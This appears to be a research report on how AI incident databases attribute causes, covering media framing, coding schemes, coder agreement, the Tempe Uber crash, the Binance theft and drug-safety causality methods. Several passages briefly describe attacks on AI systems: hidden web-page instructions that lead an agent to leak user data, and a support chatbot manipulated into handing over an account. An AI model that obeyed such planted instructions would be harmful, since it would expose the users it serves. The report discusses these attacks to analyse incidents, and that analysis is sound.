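|---|---|---|---|
| Three newspaper stories and the agency's story | 3 | 1 | Hazard |
| The same four stories and four reprints | 3 | 5 | Incident |

Reprints can cause an event to be classified as an incident even when no reporter has learned anything new. The OECD lists no step that removes reprints before the count, although Event Registry may filter out some of them.

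The reprints could also shape the summary, because the three chosen articles must come from different outlets but can all be the same story. If every set of three outlets from the eight were equally likely to rank highest, there would be a 71% chance that at least two of the three articles carried the agency's text. Without the reprints, at most one of the three could carry it.

Syndication can spread good reporting too. If the agency's reporter had discovered the missing handover, the reprints would have carried a better account to AIM. But how many outlets print a story depends on agency contracts and editors' tastes as well as the story's accuracy.

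### Coding at the peak of coverage

AIM's software runs daily on events that are one to four days old. It keeps adding articles for four days. The OECD chose this period to capture articles "during the peak of media coverage". The models write the summary and details when the entry first goes online.

Four days after an event, reporters may have spoken to witnesses, the police and a company spokesperson, but investigators have barely started. They have to secure the system's logs, interview the people who ran it and try to reproduce the failure. Publication may take longer still, as it has for the Minab strike. An entry written that early therefore records the first available explanation, which an investigation may later confirm or overturn.

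Corrections may not reach the original entry. The OECD acknowledges that AIM is likely to misclassify articles published after the window as separate events. A report that clears an AI system could therefore appear as a new entry while the old one keeps its first explanation. Mengesha and colleagues note that articles about an incident often appear months or even years later, and they expect the window to split single incidents into several entries.

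The OECD aims to follow incidents in real time, so an early, uncertain entry is better than none. The uncertainty becomes a problem when researchers later use the same entry as evidence of cause. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which would help if AIM attached them to the original entries. Unlike AIM, the AIID has no time window for additions, so its editors can add an investigation's findings whenever they appear.

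According to Paeth and colleagues, the AIAAIC Repository draws on similar public reports but uses a different method. Because the repository also includes controversies, an AIAAIC entry is weaker evidence that AI caused an event than an AIID record whose editor applied the but-for test.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Editors and models can classify only the events that reach them. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database, and the pharmacy case could have dropped out at any of them.

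| Filter | What has to happen | How the pharmacy case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can detect it | The bleeding is slight and the man never sees a doctor |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure | The doctors blame the drugs and never ask who advised him |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | The chain deletes its chat logs after a month |
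| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches somebody who reports it | The family accepts a settlement and agrees to keep quiet |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local paper covers the case, and no contributor reads it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The story criticises pharmacy chatbots without describing the man's case |

Biases at the different filters multiply. Two equally common kinds of harm might both have a 60% chance of passing each of the five filters other than attribution. If people recognise AI's part in 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, about 7% of the first and 2.3% of the second will reach the database. The first kind would then appear three times as common in the records.

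News framing also has its most direct effect on which harms enter incident records when someone decides whether AI was the cause. Mengesha and colleagues say that harms have a high chance of being included if they are dramatic and "unambiguously AI-related", such as a fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle. At the other extreme, they give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, so unless somebody compares the refusals, nobody has a reason to suspect the model and journalists have no story about AI to report.

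The word "failure" doesn't fit some cases well. In a voice-cloning scam, the software works as intended, so someone has to recognise that AI was involved, and a victim who believes the voice on the phone is real may never find out.

People can also blame AI for an event when it wasn't involved, or when nobody has proved that it was. In April 2026, thieves took almost $600 million from two cryptocurrency platforms, Drift Protocol and Kelp DAO. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Drift thieves had spent months posing as a trading firm to trick employees, and that the Kelp thieves had exploited a flaw in how one system verified transfers. Experts believed the attackers had also used AI to choose targets and design the attacks. According to the Miami Herald, this belief came from the forensics firm TRM Labs. Its investigator Nick Carlsen thought AI use was highly likely because the thefts were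 so much more sophisticated than earlier ones.

The AIM entry, the OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), omits this doubt. Its machine-written summary states that North Korean-linked groups "used AI" and that this led to the breaches at both platforms. It is unclear whether the model dropped the hedge or worked from articles that had already dropped it. Either way, the entry records AI as a cause of the breaches, although its use was only inferred from the thieves' skill.

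Mengesha and colleagues argue that incidents are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some of them probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This is plausible for total harm, but less safe to assume for a category such as AI-enabled theft, where the recorded cases may themselves be doubtful.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. US law enforcement agencies blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). News coverage has connected the theft to AI in at least three ways, some of which meet the but-for test better than others.

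One claim is that the attackers used AI. The day after the theft, Fox Business published *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026). On November 2, the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook asked in the title of a column whether the thieves had used AI (*사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, 2026). Lee wrote that this was unconfirmed but very likely, because they had broken into one of the world's best exchanges. Carlsen had reasoned similarly in April.

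24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) went further, reporting that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, was "blaming AI" for the breach. The remark it quoted, that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now", was about hacking in general. None of these stories identified an AI system that the thieves had used, so an AIID editor would have had no claim about a specific system to test.

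Binance published its own account on November 3, and headline writers drew different causes from it. *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) mentions the interview but not AI, while *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) mentions both. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the hack to vibe coding, the practice of writing software by giving instructions to an AI.

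The following steps come from Landymore's summary of Binance's account and from The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer who wanted an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advert and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software | The engineer was looking for an AI tool |
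| September | A fake recruiter gave another engineer a test assignment that contained malicious code | None reported |
| October 20 | The attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools as part of reaching two more engineers' computers | A step in the attack |
| October 29 | The attackers used an engineer's computer to drain the funds | None reported |

Landymore's headline is a poor guide to the cause. The malicious code was in Homebrew, and an advert for any other popular program might have worked too. Binance noticed the problem and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallet team. AI was the engineer's reason for going online. The incident resembles a case that Atherton and McGregor exclude, in which ordinary access controls exposed data that a company had gathered for an AI program.

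The internal AI tool is a better candidate. Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. His company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so it may gain from attention to fake interviews. His claim about the other steps fits Binance's account, though Binance was the victim.

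The tool passes the guide's but-for test if the harm would not have occurred "in substantially the same way" without it. The result depends on what that phrase means. If it refers to the route, the tool passes easily, because without it the attackers would have had to reach the two computers by other means, but almost any tool used in a crime would pass for the same reason. If it refers to the loss, the tool passes only if the attackers would not have stolen the money without it. They already controlled one engineer's computer and were reusing credentials, so they may have had other ways in. But the computer used to drain the funds may have been one of the two that the AI tool helped them reach, which would make the tool harder to rule out as a cause. The published accounts do not establish whether the attackers needed the tool to steal the money.

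The guide's security examples also leave room for judgment. Atherton and McGregor would admit a case where someone manipulates a support chatbot into handing over an account, because the chatbot's unsafe authority produces the harm. They tell editors to separate an AI system's role from ordinary cybersecurity failures. The Binance theft has elements of both. Because a system need not be the main cause, an editor could reasonably admit the theft based on the October 20 step, but not based on the headlines about AI hacking or vibe coding.

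Timing would have made the case harder for AIM. A four-day window from the theft closes on November 2, one day before Binance disclosed the role of its internal tool. An entry built on schedule could have drawn on speculation about the attackers' AI and missed the only AI system known to have played a part. Only Binance and the thieves could have corrected this sooner. Segal adds that employees fooled by a fake interview have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting they were looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but elsewhere such silence could delay or prevent the disclosures that incident records depend on.

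A cautious AIID title might be "Attackers Reportedly Used Binance's Internal AI Tool Before $6.3 Billion Cryptocurrency Theft". It reports the use of the tool and the order of events without claiming that the theft depended on the tool. A coder who had to name a single cause could not be as cautious, because they would have to choose between the hackers, the fake interview, the broad permission and the AI tool.

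## Assigning cause codes and checking that coders agree

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) decide whether an event belongs in the database, but outside groups supply the codes for its causes. According to the AIID's *List of taxonomies*, the group that contributes a coding scheme is responsible for it. In one of the three schemes the AIID currently applies, coders look for technical faults. In another, they name the actor that seems to be the main cause, and in the third, they decide whether the AI system is directly linked to the harm. The codes for a single incident can therefore point to different causes even when every coder is careful.

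### Goals, Methods and Failures

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme is meant for incidents whose technical details outsiders rarely know. A coder records what the AI system was for (the goal), how its makers built it (the method) and which technical failures led to the harm. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) expect coders to find the goal in news reports almost always and the method often. Identifying the failure usually takes expert analysis.

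Coders mark each label as "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* guide defines a known failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident and a potential failure as one that "probably" did. Coders also attach the passage from the news report that supports the label, and can explain their reasoning in a comment. Readers can check whether a label is based on an engineer's statement or a reporter's guess.

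When a news report has no technical details, the coder looks up earlier incidents in which an AI system had the same goal. For a translation error, earlier translation incidents would show which methods and failures other coders recorded. The coder then makes an informed estimate from this history and expert knowledge. Mistakes can spread this way. If coders wrongly blamed object detection for several early self-driving crashes because the press did, the next coder would use those cases as a guide. Pittaras and McGregor planned repeated rounds of correction, which could catch such errors.

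Incidents usually had several technical causes, with coders recording an average of 3.78 technical failures per incident in the first 41 incidents. Coders were often unsure of what they recorded, and marked 51% of all their labels as only "potential".

GMF coders record only technical failures, so the scheme doesn't suit a deepfake scam in which the software worked as intended. Paeth and colleagues conclude that coders don't need to apply it to such cases.

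### The MIT causal taxonomy

The MIT causal taxonomy has three fields, and the coder must choose one answer for each. "Entity" is AI, human or other. "Intent" records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal. "Timing" is before or after deployment. The MIT researchers treat deployment as beginning when end users, not only developers, use the product.

The researchers created this taxonomy to sort risks described in other people's papers and reports, so the entity field records who or what "is presented as the main cause of the risk", according to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* guide. If a coder applies that definition literally to a news story, the correct code is whatever cause the journalist emphasized. In the pharmacy case, the correct code would be "AI" for the newspaper story and "human" for the trade journal's. Counting these codes as findings about what caused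 the harms would be a mistake.

### The CSET causal link

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed its scheme to separate AI harms from other harms. The definition of AI harm in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* requires an AI system, a harm, somebody or something that suffered it, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

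Coders answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether they can link the technology directly and clearly to the outcome. According to the AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *CSETv1_Annotator-1* guide, "yes" means that the technology played a part, that its behaviour has a direct link to the harm, and that the harm "may not have occurred if the technology acted differently". This is easier to satisfy than the but-for test that AIID editors use, because "may not have" is weaker than "would not have". The "maybe" option also lets coders record an unclear link, which a yes-or-no test does not.

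Two people code each incident independently before colleagues review the result. CSET revised its definitions and examples several times so that coders would agree more often. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences. The AI Incident Database stores individual coders' answers separately, so a researcher could calculate how often coders agreed on the causal link.

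### Coverage and the cost of a single label

The table applies each scheme's definitions to the pharmacy case.

| Scheme and field | Possible answers | Pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| GMF goal | Open list | Chatbot (known) |
| GMF technology | Open list | Transformer, the usual design for language models (potential) |
| GMF technical failure | Open list | Misinformation generation hazard (known) |
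| MIT entity | AI, human, other | AI or human, depending on the source |
| MIT intent | Intentional, unintentional, other | Unintentional |
| MIT timing | Pre-deployment, post-deployment, other | Post-deployment |
| CSET causal link | Yes, no, maybe | Yes |

The pharmacy chain's decision to switch off the handover could affect only one of these codes, the MIT entity code. To record the decision there, the coder has to leave out the chatbot's wrong answer.

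Human coders have covered a small part of the AIID. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, 188 had GMF codes and 214 had CSET codes, according to Paeth and colleagues. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The MIT codes, which come from a language model, cover far more: 988 incidents according to the AIID's guide to them, and the MIT tracker now includes hundreds more. Anyone who wants cause statistics for recent incidents therefore has to rely mainly on machine coding.

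Of those 988 incidents, 699 have the entity code "AI", 281 have "human" and only eight have "other", although "other" is meant for ambiguous cases. In the first GMF sample, about half the labels were uncertain. Coders make different judgments under the two schemes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it is unlikely that the main cause was clear in 99% of incidents that coders knew mostly from the news. Coders probably had to choose a code for many incidents they were unsure about.

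The code "human" also covers people with different roles, including a scammer, a careless user, an executive who cut a safety budget and a victim who crossed the road in the wrong place. Each would call for a different remedy. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, avoid this problem by recording several factors for each incident. If hidden instructions on a web page trick an AI agent into leaking a user's data, an investigator would record both the malicious page and the agent's weak filtering of what it reads. The investigator could then consider both blocking the page and redesigning the agent.

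The MIT tracker records some of this detail outside the cause codes. According to the notes for the June 2025 update of the AI Incident Tracker (2025), each incident has a diagram of several potential causes, along with ambiguities and alternative interpretations. These help a reader who looks up a single incident, but a chart of entity codes omits them.

### The Tempe crash, coded from the press and from the investigation

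On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The crash is a useful test of cause codes because journalists covered it heavily and a federal agency later investigated it in detail.

The early reports conflicted. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that a collision would have been hard to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving. Jenkins (2018) reported in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* that the video the chief described could shift the blame to Herzberg. The Phoenix New Times later pointed out that the police investigation had only just begun at the time. Experts quoted in The Guardian, however, said footage of the crash showed a "catastrophic failure" of Uber's technology.

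Reporters also got basic facts wrong. The first of the 25 reports attached to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 4*, a Quartz article, made the car look worse by placing Herzberg at a crosswalk, when there was none at the site. Autoblog (2018) did the same by reporting that the car was travelling at 38 mph in a 35 mph zone, when the limit was 45 mph.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's data and interior video, and the operator's phone records. The table summarizes the conclusions of its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

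| Factor | Findings | Role in the crash, according to the NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She was streaming a television show and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it | Probable cause |
| Uber's safety management | Uber assessed risks poorly, rarely checked on its operators and had removed the second operator from its test cars | Contributing factor |
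| Pedestrian | Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, and tests found drugs that can impair perception and judgment | Contributing factor |
| State oversight | Arizona's transport department did not supervise automated vehicle tests sufficiently | Contributing factor |
| Software | It never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path | A limitation whose risk Uber did not manage adequately |

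The software performed badly. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. A car at 45 mph can stop in about 100 feet once the driver brakes hard on a dry road. The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid one. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash, and had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking.

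Yet the NTSB did not list the software itself as the probable cause or a contributing factor. It reasoned that a system still in development can be expected to fail, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. The operator was one of those safeguards, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention.

The codes below come from applying the written definitions to three accounts of the crash. Another coder might assign some of them differently, especially the risk subdomain, a more specific MIT category for the type of risk.

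| Field | Police chief's account | Experts in The Guardian | NTSB's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT entity | Human (the pedestrian) | AI | Human (the operator) |
| MIT intent | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| MIT timing | Pre-deployment | Pre-deployment | Pre-deployment |
| MIT risk subdomain | No good fit | Lack of capability or robustness | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| GMF technical failure | None | Generalization failure (potential) | Generalization failure (known) |
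| CSET causal link | Maybe | Yes | Yes |

The police chief's account and the NTSB's findings get the same entity code, even though they name different people as the main cause. A researcher who counted "human" codes would treat the two as equivalent. If the coder had started from The Guardian's account, the NTSB's findings would have changed the entity code from AI to human.

The investigation reduced the role attributed to AI in the crash, but it also supplied evidence of a technical failure that the police chief's account had left out, and it made the GMF label more certain. Whether it makes the crash look more or less like an AI failure therefore depends on which field a researcher counts.

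In the AIID's record, the language model assigned the codes "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", with lack of capability or robustness as the subdomain. The NTSB's final report is not among the 25 attached reports, but six of the 25 headlines mention that the operator was, or may have been, watching or streaming a show, so the model had evidence about her. It may have chosen "AI" because the car was driving itself. The model's code differs from the NTSB's probable cause, but the record doesn't show that news framing produced the difference. "Post-deployment" fits poorly because Uber, the developer, was still testing the car, and under the MIT definition deployment begins with end users.

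Early official documents can also mislead a coder. In the NTSB's preliminary report, the operator says neither of her phones was in use before the crash, which her phone records later contradicted. In November 2019, two weeks before adopting its final report, the agency released more than 400 pages of evidence. Beene and Levin (2019) reported from those documents in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*. Their headline pointed to the software, and a coder who read no further could reasonably have chosen "AI".

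### Measuring agreement with kappa

A common check on a coding scheme is to have two people code the same incidents and see how often they agree. The percentage of matching codes can be misleading, because coders sometimes agree by chance. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and choose "AI" or "human" for each. They both choose "AI" for 65 and "human" for 15. They disagree about the other 20, with each coder choosing "AI" for ten of them. Their observed agreement is 80%, and each has chosen "AI" 75 times. If they had picked codes at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "AI" for 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of incidents and "human" for 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so chance agreement is 62.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47, which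 a widely used scale classes as "moderate" agreement.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one code is very common. On the AIID's site, 958 of the 988 incidents with MIT codes are "post-deployment". Two coders who assigned timing codes at random in the same proportions would agree about 94% of the time. If two real coders agreed on 96%, their kappa would be only about 0.32.

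Severity ratings have a natural order, so a disagreement between 2 and 3 is less serious than one between 1 and 4. Quadratic weighted kappa accounts for this by squaring the distance between the ratings, so the first disagreement counts as 1 and the second as 9. The score is one minus the total observed disagreement divided by the total expected by chance. A weighted kappa of 0.31, for example, means that the coders' total squared disagreement was 69% of what would be expected by chance.

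### The MIT pilot study

In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot study of how well language models assign its tracker's codes. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten AIID incidents, one from each of seven types of risk and a second from each of the three most common types. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus code for every rating. Eight language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot classified the same incidents, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the consensus.

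| Classification | Ratings | Agreement between reviewers | Performance of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 100 | Weighted kappa 0.31, "fair" | Several models matched or beat the reviewers' agreement |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 | Weighted kappa 0.56, "moderate" | Four models did worse than chance |
| MIT causal taxonomy | 30 | Percentage of exact matches | All eight models comfortably beat the reviewers' agreement |

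The human reviewers, all experts, agreed only modestly on severity after reading the same documents under the same instructions. The researchers suggest that incomplete reports and differences in the reviewers' experience contributed. For the EU risk level, the researchers rewrote the instructions until Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reviewers' level of agreement. They wrote and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over fully to other cases. They plan to check this on incidents they held back.

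The causal result is the best of the three for the models, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The study counts exact matches and doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two coders who picked codes at random in the proportions on the AIID's site would agree on 94% of timing codes, 58% of entity codes and 50% of intent codes, an average of 67%. The ten incidents in the pilot had a different mix, so their chance rate could be higher or lower. The causal score also combines all three fields, so a model could do well on timing by always answering "post-deployment" and still be unreliable on the entity, the field that matters most for deciding whether AI or a person caused the harm.

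The comparison with human reviewers also favours the models, because it sets the models' agreement with the reviewers' consensus against the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose the two reviewers gave the same code in 21 of the 30 causal ratings, then settled the other nine by adopting the first reviewer's code in five cases and the second's in four. The first reviewer would match the consensus 26 times and the second 25 times. A model that matched it 23 times would score higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other (21), even though it matched the consensus less often than either reviewer did.

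The sample is also small. If a model matched 24 of 30 causal ratings, or 80%, its true rate could plausibly lie between about 63% and 90%. Even this range is too narrow, because the three ratings of each incident are related. The study is good evidence that language models can apply the causal scheme to news reports in a way experts often accept, but it can't establish how accurate the models are on a particular field.

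### Reliability and validity

Agreement between coders measures reliability, which is whether different coders get the same result from the same material. Validity is whether that result is correct. Coding can be reliable without being valid. The MIT pilot tested only reliability because its reviewers were limited to the AIID's reports.

This rule was sensible for the researchers' purpose, because if the reviewers had looked up court records that the models never saw, a disagreement could have reflected either different evidence or different judgment. But the rule also meant the reviewers could not detect errors in the reports. Two reviewers and eight models who read only the Quartz article about Tempe could all agree perfectly that Herzberg was at a crosswalk, even though she was not.

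Coders who all repeat the same wrong causes can still agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions in a note on its tracker that the AIID's reports vary in quality, reliability and depth of detail.

To test whether the codes are valid, researchers have to compare them with codes based on a more reliable account of the same events. For the Tempe crash, coders could work first from the early news and then from the NTSB's report. One crash is not enough to estimate an error rate, and a famous crash is a poor test for language models because they may have learned the NTSB's findings in training. Researchers would need many lesser-known incidents, each with both press coverage and a completed investigation.

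Even then, some errors would be impossible to settle. Paeth and colleagues point out that a causal claim depends on what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently, which nobody can observe. Logs and simulations can make one answer much more likely, but an incident may have neither.

### Testing whether wording changes the code

A language model could also assign a different cause code to the same facts because a journalist wrote "rogue chatbot" instead of "chatbot". Neither the MIT pilot nor the published description of the tracker's software includes a test of this, so the size of any effect on the tracker's cause codes is unknown.

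The closest evidence concerns severity ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes software that, in April 2025, sent two requests per incident to a version of Claude Sonnet. In the first, the model read the reports, summarized the incident, identified the harms and assigned the risk and cause codes. In the second, it rated the severity of the harms without seeing the commentary from the original reports, which Mylius had found contributed to wrong ratings.

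This suggests that a model's judgment can depend on how journalists discuss an event as well as on what happened. But Mylius gives no figure for the effect, and commentary may contain extra claims as well as loaded words. The safeguard protected only the severity ratings. The model still assigned cause codes in the first request, which included the commentary. Mylius reports that in spot checks, the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents, but gives no similar estimate for causes.

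Researchers could easily test the effect of framing directly by writing several versions of the same news report, with identical facts but different headlines, verbs and order, and having a model code each version several times. The repeats are necessary because models sometimes give different answers to the same text. In the MIT pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time on average over three runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. If Haiku coded each version once and chose "AI" for one headline and "human" for another, researchers could not tell whether the wording caused the difference.

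The versions would also have to keep the facts constant, because new evidence about the cause, such as the pharmacy chain having switched off the handover, should change some codes. Replacing "gave a wrong answer" with "went rogue" changes only the wording, so the codes should stay the same. If a model's codes often changed with the wording, they would partly measure journalists' style. Researchers could run the same test on human coders, who may be just as easily influenced.

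## How drug safety monitoring judges causes from unverified reports

Drug regulators have worked with unverified causal claims for decades. Once a medicine is on sale, a doctor, patient or company can report a suspected side effect without proving that the medicine caused it. Pharmacovigilance is the work of collecting these reports and working out which ones point to a real danger. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than two million reports in 2025, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026).

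Reports of drug side effects are about as unreliable as early news stories. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* quotes an earlier description of an FDA report as "a story, sometimes only a rumor", and cites an estimate that people report only about 6% of side effects. But publicity can increase the number of reports for a few side effects.

### What makes a valid report

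The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) is the EU version of an international standard for drug companies. A company can submit a case only if it has at least these four things:

- an adverse event, or another notable observation such as an overdose
- a suspected medicine
- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter

"Identifiable" means that a specific, real person exists, and a patient's age or sex is enough to show it. If someone writes in to claim that "twenty patients experienced" a rash, the letter is not a case until somebody identifies the patients. A composite narrative, such as the AIM entry that combined breaches in Canada with a British test, would fail this requirement.

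An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient who has taken a medicine, whatever the cause. It counts as an adverse reaction if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the medicine caused it. For reporting purposes, companies treat every unprompted report as a suspected reaction, even if the reporter says nothing about the cause. Regulators therefore accept cases on suspicion and judge the cause later. AIID editors, by contrast, have to make part of the causal judgment when they apply the but-for test to decide whether to admit an incident.

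Drug companies must keep the reporter's words and label their own evaluation separately. They should ask for missing facts, starting with cases that are both serious and unexpected. They should also look for duplicates, since a patient and two doctors may all report the same event. A report from someone without first-hand knowledge counts as incomplete until the company has tried to verify that the patient and the original reporter exist. By that standard, nearly every news story in an AI incident tracker is second-hand.

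### Grading the cause of a single case

Many national centres sort cases with a system from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish centre that works with the World Health Organization (WHO). The table condenses the criteria in the UMC's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment*.

| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other disease or drug that explains the event, a plausible response to stopping the drug, a specific and recognised medical event, and a satisfactory re-exposure test if one is necessary |
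| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, and a reasonable response to stopping the drug |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or somebody is still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it |

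Most cases end up as "possible" or "probable", so assessors usually start with one of those and move up or down if the criteria don't fit. The self-driving bus crash in Toyooka, whose cause the city described as unknown and under investigation, would get the temporary label "conditional" under a scheme like this. If the investigators never publish anything, the label would change to "unassessable", which is final.

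The other common tool is the Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in 1981. It has ten questions with points for each answer. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury caused by drugs, gives the questions and the scoring rules.

The pharmacy case can serve as an example if the suspected cause is the painkiller rather than the chatbot. Suppose the doctors stop the painkiller but keep the man on his blood thinner, which he needs for an artificial heart valve, and the bleeding stops within a day. They find no ulcer or other source of bleeding.

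| Question | Yes | No | Unknown | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, the leaflet lists bleeding | +1 |
| Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Yes | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Nobody tried | 0 |
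| Could another cause alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | 0 | Yes, the blood thinner | −1 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | Nobody tried | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic concentration of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No test | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | The dose never changed | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted like this before to the same or a similar drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
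| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, a hospital examination | +1 |
| **Total** | | | | | **4** |

A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". The painkiller is therefore a "possible" cause of the bleeding.

Another assessor could get a very different total from the same facts. Under the scoring rules, something that only makes a patient more susceptible is not an alternative cause. An assessor who sees the blood thinner that way, and accepts that the doctors have excluded everything else, would give +2 instead of −1 for alternative causes, raising the total to 7, or "probable". The rules also allow a "yes" on re-exposure if the link is well known and giving the drug again would be unethical. That answer would add two points and make the painkiller a "definite" cause.

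The scale also handles drug combinations badly. Assessors usually score each suspected drug separately and treat the one with the highest score as the cause. The blood thinner would get 3 points, because nobody stopped it, and the painkiller would get 4, so the painkiller would be treated as the cause even though the combination probably did the damage. LiverTox tells assessors to consider interactions, but the score does not include them. No question covers why the man took the painkiller, so the chatbot's answer and the missing handover could appear only in the written account of the case.

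### Do assessors agree?

Agreement between assessors using the Naranjo scale varies widely across studies. When three of its developers assessed 63 cases, their kappa was between 0.64 and 0.71. In a later Spanish study summarized by LiverTox, two reviewers assessed 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45%, with a kappa of 0.17. Using RUCAM, a scale made for liver injuries, they agreed on 72%, with a kappa of 0.71. LiverTox criticises the Naranjo scale for lacking specific criteria on how soon a liver injury should appear and which diagnoses to exclude. The difference between the two scales' results suggests that criteria written for one kind of harm can make assessors more consistent than general criteria do, but this evidence comes from a single comparison.

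Judging alternative causes seems especially hard. Lopez and colleagues had language models gather evidence on 1,562 pairs of drugs and events from FDA reports, and a junior assessor used it to score the pairs. The final categories matched an expert reference in 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. On the question about alternative causes, the scores matched in 85.4% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.269, so much of that agreement could be chance. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the reference also started from a junior assessor's scores, which a senior expert then reviewed.

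The Uppsala Monitoring Centre accepts much of the criticism of its own system, including that individual judgments may differ. It states that no system has produced a precise and reliable measure of how likely it is that a drug and an event are linked. It argues that standard categories can reduce disagreement and improve the scientific evaluation of a case, but says they cannot prove that a drug caused an event or turn uncertainty into certainty.

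Making assessors show their reasoning also helps them find where they disagree. Two people who score the man's bleeding at 4 and 9 can see that they differ on the blood thinner and the re-exposure rule, and can argue about those, whereas two coders who write "AI" and "human" have much less information about why they disagree. But this works only if the database stores the individual answers, since many different combinations can add up to 4.

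### Looking for patterns across many reports

Assessors can seldom establish a new side effect from one case. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* says that a safety signal, a suspected link that deserves investigation, typically requires several reports. The centre judges a series of cases by the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 set of considerations for deciding whether an association is causal.

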